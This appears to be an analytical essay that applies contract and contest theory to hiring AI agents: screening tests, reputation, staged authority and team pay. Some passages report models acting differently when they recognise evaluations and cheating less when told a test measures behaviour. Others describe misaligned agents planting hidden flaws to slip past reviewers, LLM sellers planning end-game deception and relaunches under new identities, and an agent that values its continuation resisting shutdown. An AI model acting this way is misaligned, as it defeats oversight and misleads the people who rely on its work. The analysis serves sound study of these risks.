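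Current models don't clearly fit this description. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. An agent hiding a bad aim should look better in the tests, but all six did worse in them, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them what it measured did, and a false description lowered their scores. Models succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they worked out that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 per cent of the time when they assumed it was about resisting malicious instructions. These models seem to have been trying to do what they thought the tester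 wanted, although the match between tests and real cases was only approximate.

Testers worry that an agent will behave better when it recognises a test, and a newer model comes closer to this pattern. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a forum post by peralice (2026), reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs of one test, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt mentioned that the test measured behaviour. For Fable 5.1 the figures were 57 and 53 per cent. The author calls the work very tentative, and a model might simply take the added mention as a request to behave.

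If agents don't plan, a fault that appears at a steady rate is easier to catch than the model implies, but the tests would still miss one that appears only in circumstances they don't cover.

### Making the tests realistic and grading them

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) acknowledges, as Infobae reports, that each new generation of its models is better at recognising tests. The scheme can still work as long as the agent can't tell tests from real tasks. Kovařík and colleagues point out that a company can help ensure this by limiting the real tasks to ones that resemble its tests. That is feasible when the agent fixes small bugs with a standard format, but not when it deals with customers and keeps notes from one job to the next.

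Chen and colleagues write that the scheme suits tasks that the principal can simulate and grade, and in which actions have consequences only when the task is real. They suspect that the most valuable tasks may be the hardest to simulate and grade.

In the simplified case, if the company's reviewer finds a planted flaw only half the time, a misaligned agent can plant flaws twice as often for the same risk of rejection. With nine tests, this doubles the chance of harm to 7.7 per cent. If the agent can do damage that the reviewer never notices, no number of tests will deter it from doing so.

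The opposite error is to reject aligned agents for honest mistakes. If aligned agents accidentally leave a flaw in 2 per cent of patches, 83 per cent of the agents pass nine tests but only 14 per cent pass 99. The company could forgive a few flaws, but that would also let misaligned agents plant a few without being rejected.

### The price of more tests

The theorems let the number of tests grow without accounting for the computing and reviewer time that each one takes in practice. Because such measurements take a lot of resources, peralice tried only one change to the prompt.

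Suppose one candidate in ten is misaligned, a hidden flaw costs the company 1,000 and each test costs 1. Counting only the cost of the tests and the remaining harm, six tests are best in the simplified case and reduce the expected cost from 100 to about 11.7. If a flaw cost 100,000, about 60 tests would be best, because the best number rises only with the square root of the damage.

An agent hired for many jobs needs far more testing. In the example with 1,000 tests, the company then uses the agent for 10,000 real jobs, and a misaligned agent that passes the tests plants about ten flaws in that work. To expect no more than one flaw, the company would need about as many tests as real jobs, unless it also checked the real work.

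When that much testing is too expensive, the company can limit how much damage the agent could do. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies a decision-maker who asks an AI which patients to treat without knowing whether it is aligned, and who controls what the AI learns about them. If a quarter of patients need treatment and the AI sees only an attribute that sets 1 per cent of them apart, a misaligned AI can cause at most 1 per cent to be treated wrongly, but an aligned AI can also help only that 1 per cent. The company could similarly start a new agent on a part of the billing code where it can tolerate a flaw, and widen the agent's authority later.

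## Repeated delegation: records, reputation and dismissal

A company that widens an agent's authority as its record grows also gives the operator a reason to do good work now. The bonuses discussed so far reward single tasks, but an operator that hopes for more work may devote computing power to the current patch even for a flat fee, because a good result makes its agent look more able. This motive lasts only while companies are still learning about the agent's ability. A good screening test leaves them less to learn, so it can weaken the motive.

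### What a good result earns later

Bengt Holmström worked out the link in *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999), a paper that first appeared in 1982. The simplest version has two jobs. The result of the first is

*y* = *θ* + *e* + *ε*,

where *θ* is the agent's ability, *e* is effort and *ε* is luck. Companies see *y* but not its parts, and the operator knows no more about *θ* than they do. Each job pays a flat fee in advance. Companies compete for the agent, so the fee equals the result they expect.

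No job follows the second one, so the operator makes no effort on it and the fee equals the agent's estimated ability. To form the estimate, companies average what they believed before, *m*, with what the first result suggests. They expect an effort of *ê* on the first job, so the result suggests an ability of *y* − *ê*. Each part counts in proportion to its precision, which is one divided by its variance. If the earlier belief has precision *h* and the result has precision *s*, the estimate is

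(*hm* + *s*(*y* − *ê*)) / (*h* + *s*).

One more unit of effort raises *y* by 1, and so raises the second fee by

*s* / (*h* + *s*).

An operator adds effort until another unit would cost more than it returns. Companies expect this effort, so on average it doesn't mislead them about the agent's ability. But an operator that did less than they expect would make its agent look less able than it is.

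In the table, each job has a precision of 1. Precisions add up, so a test as informative as three jobs raises the precision of earlier knowledge from 1 to 4. The last column shows the share of the first result that the operator would have to receive, in addition to the incentive from the second fee, to choose the efficient effort. That effort is 1, assuming that *e* units of effort cost *e*²/2.

| What companies have to go on | Earlier precision | Return to effort | Share needed |
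|---|---|---|---|
| The general population of agents | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The same, plus a test worth three jobs | 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| The same, plus a record of 99 jobs | 100 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Robert Gibbons and Kevin J. Murphy (1992), in *Optimal Incentive Contracts in the Presence of Career Concerns*, conclude that pay should depend more on results when the career motive is weak. They found that pay followed results more closely for chief executives nearing retirement. A company that can't charge an entry fee would offer smaller shares than those in the table, since a large share leaves the operator a large rent. In the running example, a better test let the company cut its bonus. But if the operator was also working for its reputation, the same test removes part of that motive, and the bonus may have to rise.

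The test may still be worth buying, even though it reduces effort. If the precision before the test is 1, ability has a standard deviation of 1, and a company that tests two candidates and hires the better one gains about 0.49 in expected ability. Effort falls from 0.5 to 0.2, a loss of about 0.2 after allowing for the effort saved. A company with only one candidate has no one to choose between, so it would bear this loss and gain nothing from the test.

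Some of Holmström's assumptions fit AI agents poorly. An operator that has run its own benchmarks probably knows more about *θ* than its customers do. Many operators also charge list prices, so a good record would bring them more customers rather than a higher fee. The prospect of more customers is just as good a motive, but only if future customers can see the record and use it to choose.

### Keeping the better agent or punishing the bad result

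A company's threat to refuse further work to any agent whose patch fails may not be credible. James Fearon (1999) explains why in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*. His principals are voters, who would like politicians to believe that they will lose their seats if they perform poorly. If all politicians were alike, voters would lose nothing by carrying out the threat, because the replacement would be as good. But if politicians differ even slightly, a voter on election day does better to choose whichever candidate seems the better type, because punishing poor effort after the fact brings the voter nothing.

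The company with the billing bug is in the same position. Suppose it pays a bonus of 2.5, so that both types work, and can replace its agent only with an untested one, which has a 50% chance of being strong. The company will dismiss its current agent when the chance that this agent is strong falls below 50%.

| Current agent | Chance it is strong | After one failure | After two failures | Dismissed after |
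|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untested | 50% | 20% | 6% | One failure |
| Passed the 90 per cent test | 90% | 69% | 36% | Two failures |
| Passed a perfect test | 100% | 100% | 100% | Never |

A better test makes the agent's position safer. A company with a tested replacement waiting would be stricter and would dismiss the second agent after one failure, because the agent's 69 per cent is less than the replacement's 90. Even then, it would never dismiss an agent it knew to be strong.

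Even when a company only selects agents, the operator has some reason to make an effort, because a failure makes its agent look weak. This is the same motive Holmström described, and it is strongest when the company knows least about the agent.

### What commitment changes

A company that can bind itself in advance can punish a result even when the result tells it nothing about ability. Suppose it knows that its agent is strong, and promises another patch after each success and no more work after a failure. Let *δ* be the chance that there is another patch to hand out, and *V* what the relationship is worth to the operator at the start of a patch. A success now brings the bonus *b* plus *δV*. Effort raises the chance of success by 0.5 and costs 1, so the operator works if

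*b* + *δV* ≥ 2.

If it works on every patch, *V* = (0.9*b* − 1) / (1 − 0.9*δ*). Substituting this gives the smallest bonus that is enough:

*b* = 2 − 0.8*δ*.

When *δ* is 0.9, the company can offer a bonus of 1.28 instead of 2, which saves it about 0.65 per patch. But it then has to replace a strong agent whenever a patch fails by bad luck, which happens one time in ten. The company saves money overall if finding another strong agent costs less than about 7.

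But when a patch fails, the company would rather keep the agent than pay to search for a replacement. An operator that expects this will idle if paid 1.28, so the company must pay 2 again. The disguised tests in the last section had the same weakness, since without commitment they could screen agents but not discipline them. An automatic dismissal rule that the company can't override would solve the problem, and a marketplace with thousands of agents might keep to a published rule to protect its reputation.

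### The persistence theorem

Su applies this kind of reasoning to an AI agent that keeps its memory, account and history from one task to the next. In the persistence theorem, the agent chooses high or low effort for each task and receives a bonus for each verified success. After a verified failure, the principal stops paying bonuses forever. If *u*ₕ and *u*ₗ are the agent's payoffs per task from high and low effort, and low effort pays more in the short run, high effort is worthwhile when

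*δ* ≥ (*u*ₗ − *u*ₕ) / *u*ₗ.

Here *δ* is the weight the agent gives to the next task. The theorem implies that a long relationship can make up for weak verification or a small bonus.

The threshold in the proof is too low because the proof assumes that honest work never fails and that the principal always catches idling, although effort is hidden and luck affects the result. For the strong agent in the running example, a bonus of 1.5 gives *u*ₕ = 0.35 and *u*ₗ = 0.6, so the formula gives a threshold of *δ* = 0.42. But one honest patch in ten fails and four idle ones in ten succeed, and the calculation above, which allows for both, gives 0.625. At a bonus of 1.2, the formula gives 0.83 and the corrected threshold is 1, so even near-certain future work is not enough. The theorem also assumes that the principal carries out its threat, which Fearon's argument puts in doubt.

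Su's simulation does not test whether tenure motivates effort. Removing the agent's tenure changed the return on computing by 0.1 per cent, because the bonuses were already large enough to motivate effort on their own. Su acknowledges this and calls the untested case of weak verification and a smaller bonus the most important follow-up. Effort does fade in the simulation when nobody renews the contract, with a half-life of 41.5 tasks under a fixed prompt, but this follows from the simulator's built-in decay constant of 60 tasks for that condition, which implies a half-life of 41.6.

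For an operator, *δ* is the chance of repeat business. For the theorem to apply to the AI system itself, the model must act as if its own continuation mattered, and in Su's 240-run experiment a line about continued employment had no detectable effect. Su acknowledges that an agent that did value its continuation would have a reason to resist being shut down, and proposes letting the principal erase the agent's history at any time, without negotiation. That makes the agent easier to control but the promise of future work less believable.

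### Records that operators can copy, update or abandon

A human worker's record stays with that person, but an AI agent's record may belong to the model, to a particular version of it, to a running copy with its own memory, or to the operator.

Copies of one model build up a shared record very quickly. This is very useful for selection, because a company can learn from thousands of jobs done for others, but it leaves hardly any career motive, because after 99 jobs the next one moves the estimate by only about 1 per cent. If several operators run the same model under one shared record, each also gets only part of the benefit from its own good work. It would help to keep separate records for the model version and the operator. Ability depends mainly on the model version, so that record can pool results from every operator, but each operator decides how much to spend on checks and tokens and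 so needs a record of its own.

Updates can strengthen or weaken the career motive, depending on when they happen. A past update makes old results less informative, so *h* falls and the return to effort rises. An update that the operator expects before the next job lowers the return, because today's result will be less informative about the new version. If only a fraction *r* of an agent's advantage over the average survives the update, the return is *r* times as large. An operator about to replace its model entirely has no career motive, unless customers also judge the operator by its past conduct.

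The operator can also abandon a bad record and relaunch the agent under a new name. If an untested agent fails its first patch, the company puts the chance that it is strong at 20 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a new name. If every agent that failed its first patch came back this way, there would in the long run be about 39 relaunched names, mostly belonging to weak agents, for every 100 real newcomers. The share of strong agents among new names would fall from 50 to 40 per cent, so companies would trust honest newcomers less. Tying the record to the operator's legal identity would prevent such relaunches, and requiring a deposit for each new name would discourage them.

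Su's proposed software keeps a ledger of an agent's creation date, completed review periods, memory policy, promotions and demotions. It uses these to compute a continuity score between 0 and 1, which drops to 0 when the principal resets the agent. The ledger can show that a deployment has continued inside one company, but it can't stop an operator from opening a new account elsewhere.

### Staged autonomy

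A company can reward a good record with wider permissions instead of money. Su sets out five levels of authority. An agent starts by reading files, then may write drafts, send messages and run code. At the top level it may spend money or delete data, but the principal must approve each such action. The agent needs verified good work to be promoted and is demoted after a verified incident. In the simulation, holding the agent at the middle level cut the return on computing by 48 per cent. Most of that drop probably occurred because the agent could not complete tasks that needed higher authority, so the result doesn't show that hope of promotion made the agent work harder.

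Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, gives a formal reason for giving an agent authority in stages. In Tian's model, only the agent knows its aims, abilities and beliefs, which may change over time. In each period the agent reports to the principal, may learn something more, and then chooses an action that the principal may not see. As in Bergemann and colleagues' model, it can hide an ability but can't always claim one it lacks. The principal commits at the start to a rule that sets permissions, rewards and the use of monitoring evidence after every possible history. Future permissions therefore give the agent an incentive to report honestly and behave well.

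Tian solves exactly a simple case in which the type is a single number and costs are quadratic. The principal gives the agent less authority than would be efficient, for two reasons. The first is the rent the agent would earn from its initial private knowledge. If the type keeps a fixed fraction of its distance from the average from one period to the next, this part of the restriction keeps the same fraction of its size. The second is hidden action, which limits authority whenever the available rewards are too weak to support good conduct. This part need not shrink, so authority need not grow steadily, and even the best initial type may face a restriction.

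The first part shrinks because what the agent knew at the start matters less as its type changes, not because the agent has earned trust. If the fraction is 0.8, about 11 per cent of the restriction remains after ten periods, but at 0.99 about 90 per cent does. An agent that runs on the same model throughout is closer to the second case. Most of the increase in its authority would then have to be justified by the usual practical reason for staging, which is to learn from the record while mistakes do little harm. Tian's assumption that the company can commit to a rule is also demanding, because a company that learned something new about its agent would often want to change the rule.

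### Markets in which only conduct can vary

Researchers have begun to test reputation in simulated markets where language models act as both buyers and sellers. In three of these experiments, all sellers in the same market run on the same model with the same instructions. Buyers therefore can't use sellers' records to find a more able one, and any effect of reputation has to come from how sellers behave.

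*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) studies a market like those for medical treatment or car repair. Four experts trade with four consumers, all played by GPT-5.1. Each consumer is equally likely to have a small or a big problem. A cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and solves only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and solves both. A solution is worth 10 to the consumer, who can instead stay out of the market and keep 1.6. Experts can undertreat a big problem, overtreat a small one, or charge for the expensive treatment after giving the cheap one.

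Erlei and Meub first ran 600 one-round markets. Without any rules, consumers stayed out of the market unless the experts were instructed to maximise both sides' joint payoff. Under a liability rule that forced experts to solve the problem, every consumer entered, but experts with no stated objective or a selfish one still overcharged. The rule mainly removes the option of undertreating rather than motivating better conduct, and the experiment tested it only in single rounds.

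The reputation test lasted 16 rounds, with 15 markets for each condition. Consumers could recognise experts they had used before in half the conditions, while the labels changed every round in the rest. The table gives average incomes over all rounds in markets with no other rules.

| Experts' stated objective | Total income, no reputation | Total income, reputation | Consumers' income, no reputation | Consumers' income, reputation |
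|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 234 | 322 | 103 | 184 |
| Maximise own payoff | 244 | 155 | 160 | 55 |

Reputation helped consumers in one case and hurt them in the other, where they would have earned 102 by staying out. It did little to make experts more honest. Experts with no objective undertreated 99.8 per cent of big problems without reputation and 86.7 per cent with it, while selfish experts undertreated all of them either way. In an earlier experiment with people, the rate was 73 per cent without reputation and 64 per cent with it. Telling GPT-5.1 to care about fairness or the joint payoff reduced undertreatment far more than any record did, to below 7 per cent.

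The problem seems to be the consumers, who chose mainly by price and kept returning to experts that had cheated them, so a good record earned an expert very little. Holmström's motive depends on buyers acting on what they learn, and a company that leaves its purchasing to an AI agent should check that the agent does so. The last round was also known in advance. In theory, when all sellers are known to be selfish, this removes the value of a reputation, because a reputation is worthless in the final round and therefore in every round before it.

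In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied a market for goods in which GPT-4o played both sellers and buyers. Each round, a seller chose the true and the advertised quality of its products. An honest high-quality sale earned the seller 4, an honest low-quality sale earned 1, and selling low quality as high earned 6 while costing the buyer 4. Buyers' ratings became public after a delay. In a second version, sellers could also back a claim with a deposit of 8, which a deceived buyer could win by paying 1 to challenge the claim. A seller who cheated on a backed claim and was challenged lost 2 overall. Cheating on backed claims earns less on average than honest high-quality sales once buyers challenge more than a quarter of the deceptive sales, because 6 − 8 × 0.25 = 4.

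| Average of five runs | Ratings only | Ratings and deposits |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented sales | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| All sales | 357 | 462 |
| Sellers' profit | 1,234 | 1,625 |
| Buyers' gain | 776 | 1,485 |

Results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 21.5 for misrepresented sales under ratings alone. Both versions had ratings, so the comparison measures only the effect of adding deposits. When Lei and colleagues asked the sellers about their plans, every one intended to cheat near the end, and 63 per cent of answers showed an intention to return under a new identity. These are stated plans, but they match the situations in which a record should fail in theory. Deposits don't depend on future business, so they still work in the last round. They were less reliable in a simulated price war, where misrepresented sales averaged 8.0 with deposits and 9.8 without.

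The cleanest test of conduct comes from a July 2026 preprint by Yang, Fan and colleagues, *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*. Their merchants write product listings and can invent attributes to attract buyers. Told to be honest but put under competitive pressure, various models still did so in 63 to 80 per cent of listings. The platform never learns which claims are true. It sees only complaints, some of them mistaken, and lowers a seller's reputation by

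*c*(1 + *λr*) × max(0, *D* − *τ*),

where *D* is the complaint rate, *r* is the current reputation from 0 to 1, and *c* sets the general severity. The threshold *τ*, about 0.075, forgives the level of complaints that an honest seller would attract by mistake. With *λ* at about 3.6, the same excess of complaints costs a seller with a perfect reputation 1.64 times as much as one with half that reputation. Yang and colleagues assume that buyers examine a trusted seller's claims less closely, so each lie produces fewer complaints.

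This rule is a sanction in Fearon's sense. Under this rule, the company reacts more strongly to one bad result from a seller with a long good record, whereas a company that only updated its beliefs would usually react less. The platform has to commit to the rule.

To see whether the penalty changed behavior, Yang and colleagues compared merchants that lost reputation by lying with merchants whose reputation stayed high whatever they wrote. In all the models tested, merchants invented much less when lying reduced their sales. The penalty worked through a short note that merchants received only after their score had fallen, with an instruction to reconsider what might have caused the loss. A placebo note with the same timing did not account for the effect. The result therefore applies to a penalty combined with a reminder, and these models may not have connected lost sales with their own lies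 without the reminder.

### A market in which skill varies

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) presents a market that allows selection on ability. Agents have hidden skills and a public reputation for each kind of task. In each round, an agent either bids for jobs or trains to improve a skill, and the platform weighs price against reputation when it awards the work. In the main experiments, the quality of the work depends on skill and chance, and agents do not choose how much effort to put into a job.

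Eight language models and two fixed strategies competed for jobs over 100 rounds. Each round offered 16 jobs, and each agent could take at most three. GPT-OSS-120B won the largest market share, 15 per cent. Its average reputation was 3.34 stars, almost the same as the 3.33 of a fixed strategy that won 5.2 per cent. GPT-OSS-120B won more work partly because it bid less. Its winning bids averaged 55 per cent of the client's budget, against 80 per cent for the fixed strategy. A good record therefore does not guarantee more work, even on a platform that gives reputation more weight than price.

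In their baseline check, Chiu and colleagues discount old results by 15 per cent with each new one, so the latest job counts for about 13 per cent of the score however long the record. Without discounting, it would count for about 1 per cent after a hundred jobs. Discounting makes the record a poorer guide to a fixed ability, but it preserves the agent's reason to make an effort. It also suits agents that change with updates or training.

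In most runs, agents earned a flat fee, so they gained from good work only through reputation. When Chiu and colleagues tied pay to quality, clients' average score for the value they received rose from 0.31 to 0.66 across a range of market designs. Agents also trained more on average, though this varied with how the reputation system worked. Training is costly and improves an agent's later results, but it changes the agent's type rather than the care it takes over one job. When agents can take many jobs at once, those with the best records can also dominate the market. In simulations with simple random agents, the Gini coefficient for the distribution of work was 0.70 with one kind of job and 0.24 with 64, where 0 means all agents get equal amounts of work and a value near 1 means one agent gets everything.

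None of the four experiments varies hidden ability and effort on the job together, so none tests whether better screening makes agents try less. An experiment could test this by assigning each operator a strong or weak model without telling buyers which, letting operators choose a token budget for each job, and showing buyers accurate test scores in half the markets. If Holmström's result carries over, operators in the markets with scores would use fewer tokens on early jobs, provided that buyers used the records.

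## Choosing several agents at once: contests and teams

A company that can't tell which agent is best could give the billing bug to several at once. It can let them compete for a prize, or put them on one team and pay them for the joint result. Each agent's effort depends on who else takes part, so the company can't judge a candidate in isolation. A strong entrant can make the others give up, and an extra team member can raise the pay the others need to keep working.

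### When excluding the strongest agent brings more effort

In a contest, every operator pays for its own computing, but only the winner gets the prize. In an all-pay auction, the agent that makes the most effort is certain to win. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries note in *The all-pay auction with complete information* (1996) that economists use this model for research races and political contests. In a lottery contest, an agent's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. A prize for the fastest code comes close to an all-pay auction, because the company can measure speed exactly. If a reviewer picks the winner on general impression, the lottery contest is the better model, because luck plays a part.

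Effort here means the quality an agent adds, whatever that costs it. Suppose three agents value the prize at 20, 5 and 4 units of effort. The prize may be the same sum of money for all three. If that sum is 5, a unit of effort costs them 0.25, 1 and 1.25 respectively, and the agent with the highest value is the most efficient.

In the all-pay auction, the second agent never spends more than 5, because that is all the prize is worth to it. So the strongest agent never needs to spend more than 5 either. Neither can settle on a fixed effort, since a rival that knew it would either go slightly higher or give up. Gale and Stegeman (1994), in *Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions*, describe the equilibrium. The strongest agent picks its effort at random between 0 and 5, which averages 2.5. The second agent makes no effort 75 per cent of the time and otherwise picks from the same range, which averages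 0.625 overall. The third never tries. With *v*₁ and *v*₂ for the two highest values, expected total effort is

(*v*₁ + *v*₂)*v*₂ / (2*v*₁),

or 3.125 here.

If the company bars the strongest agent, the two highest remaining values are 5 and 4, and total effort rises to 3.6. No agent now puts in more effort than 4, but the weaker of the two gives up only 20 per cent of the time. Gale and Stegeman credit this result to a 1993 paper by Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, in which a politician collects more by excluding the lobbyist who most wants a favour.

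The lottery contest gives the opposite answer. When two agents compete, total effort is

*v*₁*v*₂ / (*v*₁ + *v*₂),

a special case of a formula in Thach, Chan and colleagues (2026), *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests*. With all three agents admitted, the strongest spends 3.2 and the second 0.8. The third is exactly at the point where trying stops being worthwhile. The total is 4, and it falls to about 2.22 without the strongest agent. In this contest, no level of effort makes the strongest agent safe, so it keeps spending as long as a little more effort improves its odds enough. Its presence does discourage the others, but it adds more effort than they withdraw. Fang (2002), in *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying*, shows that the exclusion principle does not apply to lottery contests.

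### Total effort or the best result

The company will merge only one patch, so it probably cares about the best result more than the total.

| | All three admitted | Strongest excluded |
|---|---|---|
| All-pay auction, total effort | 3.125 | 3.6 |
| All-pay auction, expected best effort | 2.71 | 2.53 |
| Lottery contest, total effort | 4 | 2.22 |
| Lottery contest, best effort | 3.2 | 1.23 |

By that standard, excluding the strongest agent is a mistake even in the all-pay auction. But if the third agent valued the prize at more than about 4.2 instead of 4, the two weaker agents would be so evenly matched that exclusion would raise the best effort too.

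Total effort matters more when the company can use the losing entries. Thach and colleagues give the example of a machine-learning contest whose organiser combines several classifiers into a stronger one. They also mention platforms that want many varied designs or want participants to learn a skill.

Gale and Stegeman argue that a company does better to handicap the strongest agent than to exclude it. Suppose that agent wins only if it beats every rival by almost 15. It then exerts effort between 15 and 20, its rival behaves as before, and expected total effort rises to about 18.1. *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Contests* also finds that the exclusion principle no longer applies in all-pay auctions when the organiser can bias the rules freely.

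Both remedies require the company to know which agent is strongest, and both give that agent's operator a reason to hide this. Under the plain rules, the operator of the strongest agent expects a profit of 15. Exclusion takes away all of that profit and the handicap takes away nearly all of it, so an operator that expected either would have its agent do badly on purpose in a screening test.

Agents can also sort themselves badly when they choose between contests. Suppose the company runs two identical lottery contests and each of the three agents may enter one. Thach and colleagues prove that in simple cases like this, no agent regrets its choice if the agents choose in order of value and each picks the contest that suits it best. The strongest agent enters one contest and the other two enter the other. The strongest agent then wins unopposed without any effort, and total effort is only 2.22.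 A platform can recommend a different split, but it can't force agents to follow it. A minimum standard for winning would at least make the unopposed agent do some work.

### What being shortlisted tells an agent

Companies more often exclude the weakest candidates. *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies an organiser that sees every applicant's ability and admits only the best few. Each admitted agent knows its own ability, the range of abilities in the population, and that it was admitted. If costs are proportional to effort, an agent of ability *x* has a cost of *e*/*x* for an effort of *e*.

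Being shortlisted makes each remaining rival look stronger but can still improve an agent's chance of winning. For example, in an open contest among ten agents, one that is better than 90 per cent of the population has a 39 per cent chance of being the best, and any particular rival has a 10 per cent chance of being stronger. If the agent learns that it is on a shortlist of two, the chance that its one rival is stronger rises to 50 per cent, but its own chance of winning also rises to 50 per cent because the other eight have gone. With a shortlist of three, its chance of winning would be about 41 per cent.

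Liu and colleagues use the equilibrium derived from these beliefs to find the best shortlist. If the organiser wants the highest single effort, it should admit two agents and give the winner the whole prize. If it wants the most total effort and costs are proportional to effort, it should pay equal prizes to every shortlisted agent except the one that comes last. The best shortlist length is then a fixed share of the applicants. This share is 15.07 per cent if abilities are spread evenly from zero upwards, 9.70 per cent if they follow an exponential distribution, and never more than 31.62 per cent in a large field. The reasoning is that an extra rival without an extra prize lowers everyone's chance of winning.

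These numbers aren't reliable yet, because the equilibrium behind them fails a simple check. Take ten applicants with abilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, a prize of 1 and a shortlist of two. The formula gives an agent of ability 0.9 an effort of 1.02, which costs it 1.14 for an even chance of winning 1, so the agent would do better to make no effort. The derivation finds an effort at which a tiny change makes no difference to the agent, but doesn't confirm that this effort is better than the alternatives. The paper also concludes that total effort grows in proportion to the number of applicants. This is impossible with a fixed prize and a limit on ability, because the agents' combined costs would eventually exceed what they could win.

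Effort changes less if the company announces the two finalists' abilities, so that the solution for the all-pay auction applies. In the same example, the best effort then averages 0.53, compared with 0.45 in an open contest where each of the ten agents knows only its own ability. Total effort drops slightly, from 0.82 to 0.78. The improvement in the best effort comes from the announcement, not the shortlist, because the eight weakest agents would make no effort even if the company admitted all ten and published their abilities.

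A real screening test also reveals less about rivals than selection does in this model, because Liu and colleagues assume that the organiser sees ability exactly. In the running example, the test would raise a finalist's estimate of the probability that its rival is strong from 50 to 90 per cent.

### Free riding in teams

The members of a team share the value of one result. In a 1982 paper on moral hazard in teams, Bengt Holmström explained why sharing weakens effort. An agent chooses the efficient effort if it receives all the extra value it creates, but two agents who divide the value of the result can't both receive all of the extra. Holmström proved that no rule for dividing the full value among the members makes all of them choose the efficient effort.

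For example, suppose each unit of effort adds 1 to the team's output and *e* units cost an agent *e*²/2. The efficient effort is 1 per agent. Two agents that split the output equally each choose 0.5, and their joint surplus is 0.75 instead of 1. Ten agents each choose 0.1, and the surplus is 0.95 instead of 5.

Holmström's remedy is to bring in someone outside the team who can keep the output. If the team reaches the efficient output, its members share all of it, and if the team falls short, they get nothing. Any agent that slacks then loses its entire payment. This works well when output depends only on effort, but when a good patch can fail by bad luck, the rule also punishes teams that did everything right.

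Some language models seem to free-ride and others don't, as Malenfant's Dialogue Moral Hazard Game showed. Their operators have the usual reason to free-ride if each pays for its own agent's computing.

### Choosing the team and its pay together

A company that hires a team is already an outsider in Holmström's sense, because it keeps whatever it doesn't pay out. Suppose it sees only whether the whole project succeeds, and pays each member a share of the value if it does. If the others work, the smallest share that gets an agent to work is

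cost / (contribution × value of success).

This is the same bonus as in the single-agent case, except that an agent's contribution to the chance of success depends on who else is on the team.

Suppose the project is worth 1 and effort costs each agent 0.04. An agent that works has a 0.5 chance of completing the project, independently of the others, and an agent that idles has no chance. If every agent works, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.5 with one agent, 0.75 with two and 0.875 with three.

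| Team size | Success rate | Contribution of each agent | Share for each agent | Company keeps | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.32 | 0.035 | 0.755 |

The third agent raises the success rate by 12.5 points and costs 0.04, so it increases the joint surplus. But it also halves each other agent's contribution, which doubles the share each agent needs. Three shares of 0.32 leave the company almost nothing, so the best team has two members. If the company could see effort and pay 0.04 for it, the best team would have four.

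The company therefore has to choose the team and the pay together. Dütting and colleagues frame this as finding the set of agents that leaves the company with the most after it pays each agent the share required for that set.

Better screening can make the best team smaller. If the company found an agent that succeeds 80 per cent of the time, that agent alone would need a share of 0.05, and the company would keep 0.76. Adding one of the 50 per cent agents would raise the success rate to 90 per cent. The weaker agent would contribute only 10 percentage points and need a share of 0.4, while the better agent's share would double to 0.1, so the company would keep 0.45. Adding a second 80 per cent agent instead would also lower the company's payoff, to 0.48.

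Free riding is less of a problem when every agent's work is essential. Suppose two agents handle successive stages of a repair, and the repair works only if both stages do. Each stage works 90 per cent of the time if its agent makes an effort and 30 per cent if it doesn't. One idle agent lowers the success rate from 81 to 27 per cent, so a share of about 0.074 each is enough to motivate both, and the company keeps 0.69. But if each agent expects the other to idle, neither has a reason to work, because effort would raise the success rate by only 18 points. Dütting and colleagues assume that agents settle on the equilibrium that is best for the principal. A company that doesn't want to rely on this can raise one agent's share to about 0.22. That agent will then work whatever the other does, which gives the other a reason to work too. The company keeps 0.57 and pays two identical agents very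 different amounts.

Dütting and colleagues report that finding the best team among many candidates is NP-hard even when contributions simply add up, although algorithms can then get as close to the best payoff as one likes. When each agent contributes less as the team grows, an efficient algorithm can guarantee a fixed fraction of the best payoff, but there is a limit to how close any efficient algorithm can get. These algorithms first look for a set of agents with a good chance of success, then remove some until those that remain contribute enough to need only modest shares. They require the success rate of each team they consider. A company could measure this for AI agents by running the team on a batch of old bugs, but it could hardly do the same with every combination of human applicants.

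The company can avoid this problem if it can judge each agent's work separately. If three agents each submit a patch, it can test all three and pay 0.08 for each patch that works. Every agent then has the same incentive as if it were working alone, and the company can hire four and keep about 0.78. The team formula applies when the work arrives as one product and nobody can trace a success or failure to a particular agent.

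### Adjusting the team instead of the bonus

In the examples so far, larger teams need larger shares. Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, reaches a different conclusion in a model where agents dislike risk. Each agent's effort adds the same amount to the team's output, whatever the others do. The company sees only a noisy measure of the total and pays each agent a fixed fee plus a rate for each measured unit. The noise grows faster than the team, so members of a larger team bear more risk, and the company has to compensate them for it.

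In one of Ray's cases, the variance of the noise is *σ*² times the square of the team size *n*. If a unit of output is worth *q*, the best rate for a given team size is

*q* / (1 + *rcσ*²*n*²),

where *r* measures aversion to risk and *c* the cost of effort. The best team size is 1/√(*rcσ*²). Substituting it into the formula gives a rate of *q*/2, whatever the noise, the cost or the aversion to risk.

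The table shows how quadrupling the variance affects a team of ten. Each unit of output is worth 1, and the company's initial payoff is set at 100.

| | Before | After, still ten agents | After, five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate per unit of output | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Company's payoff | 100 | 40 | 50 |

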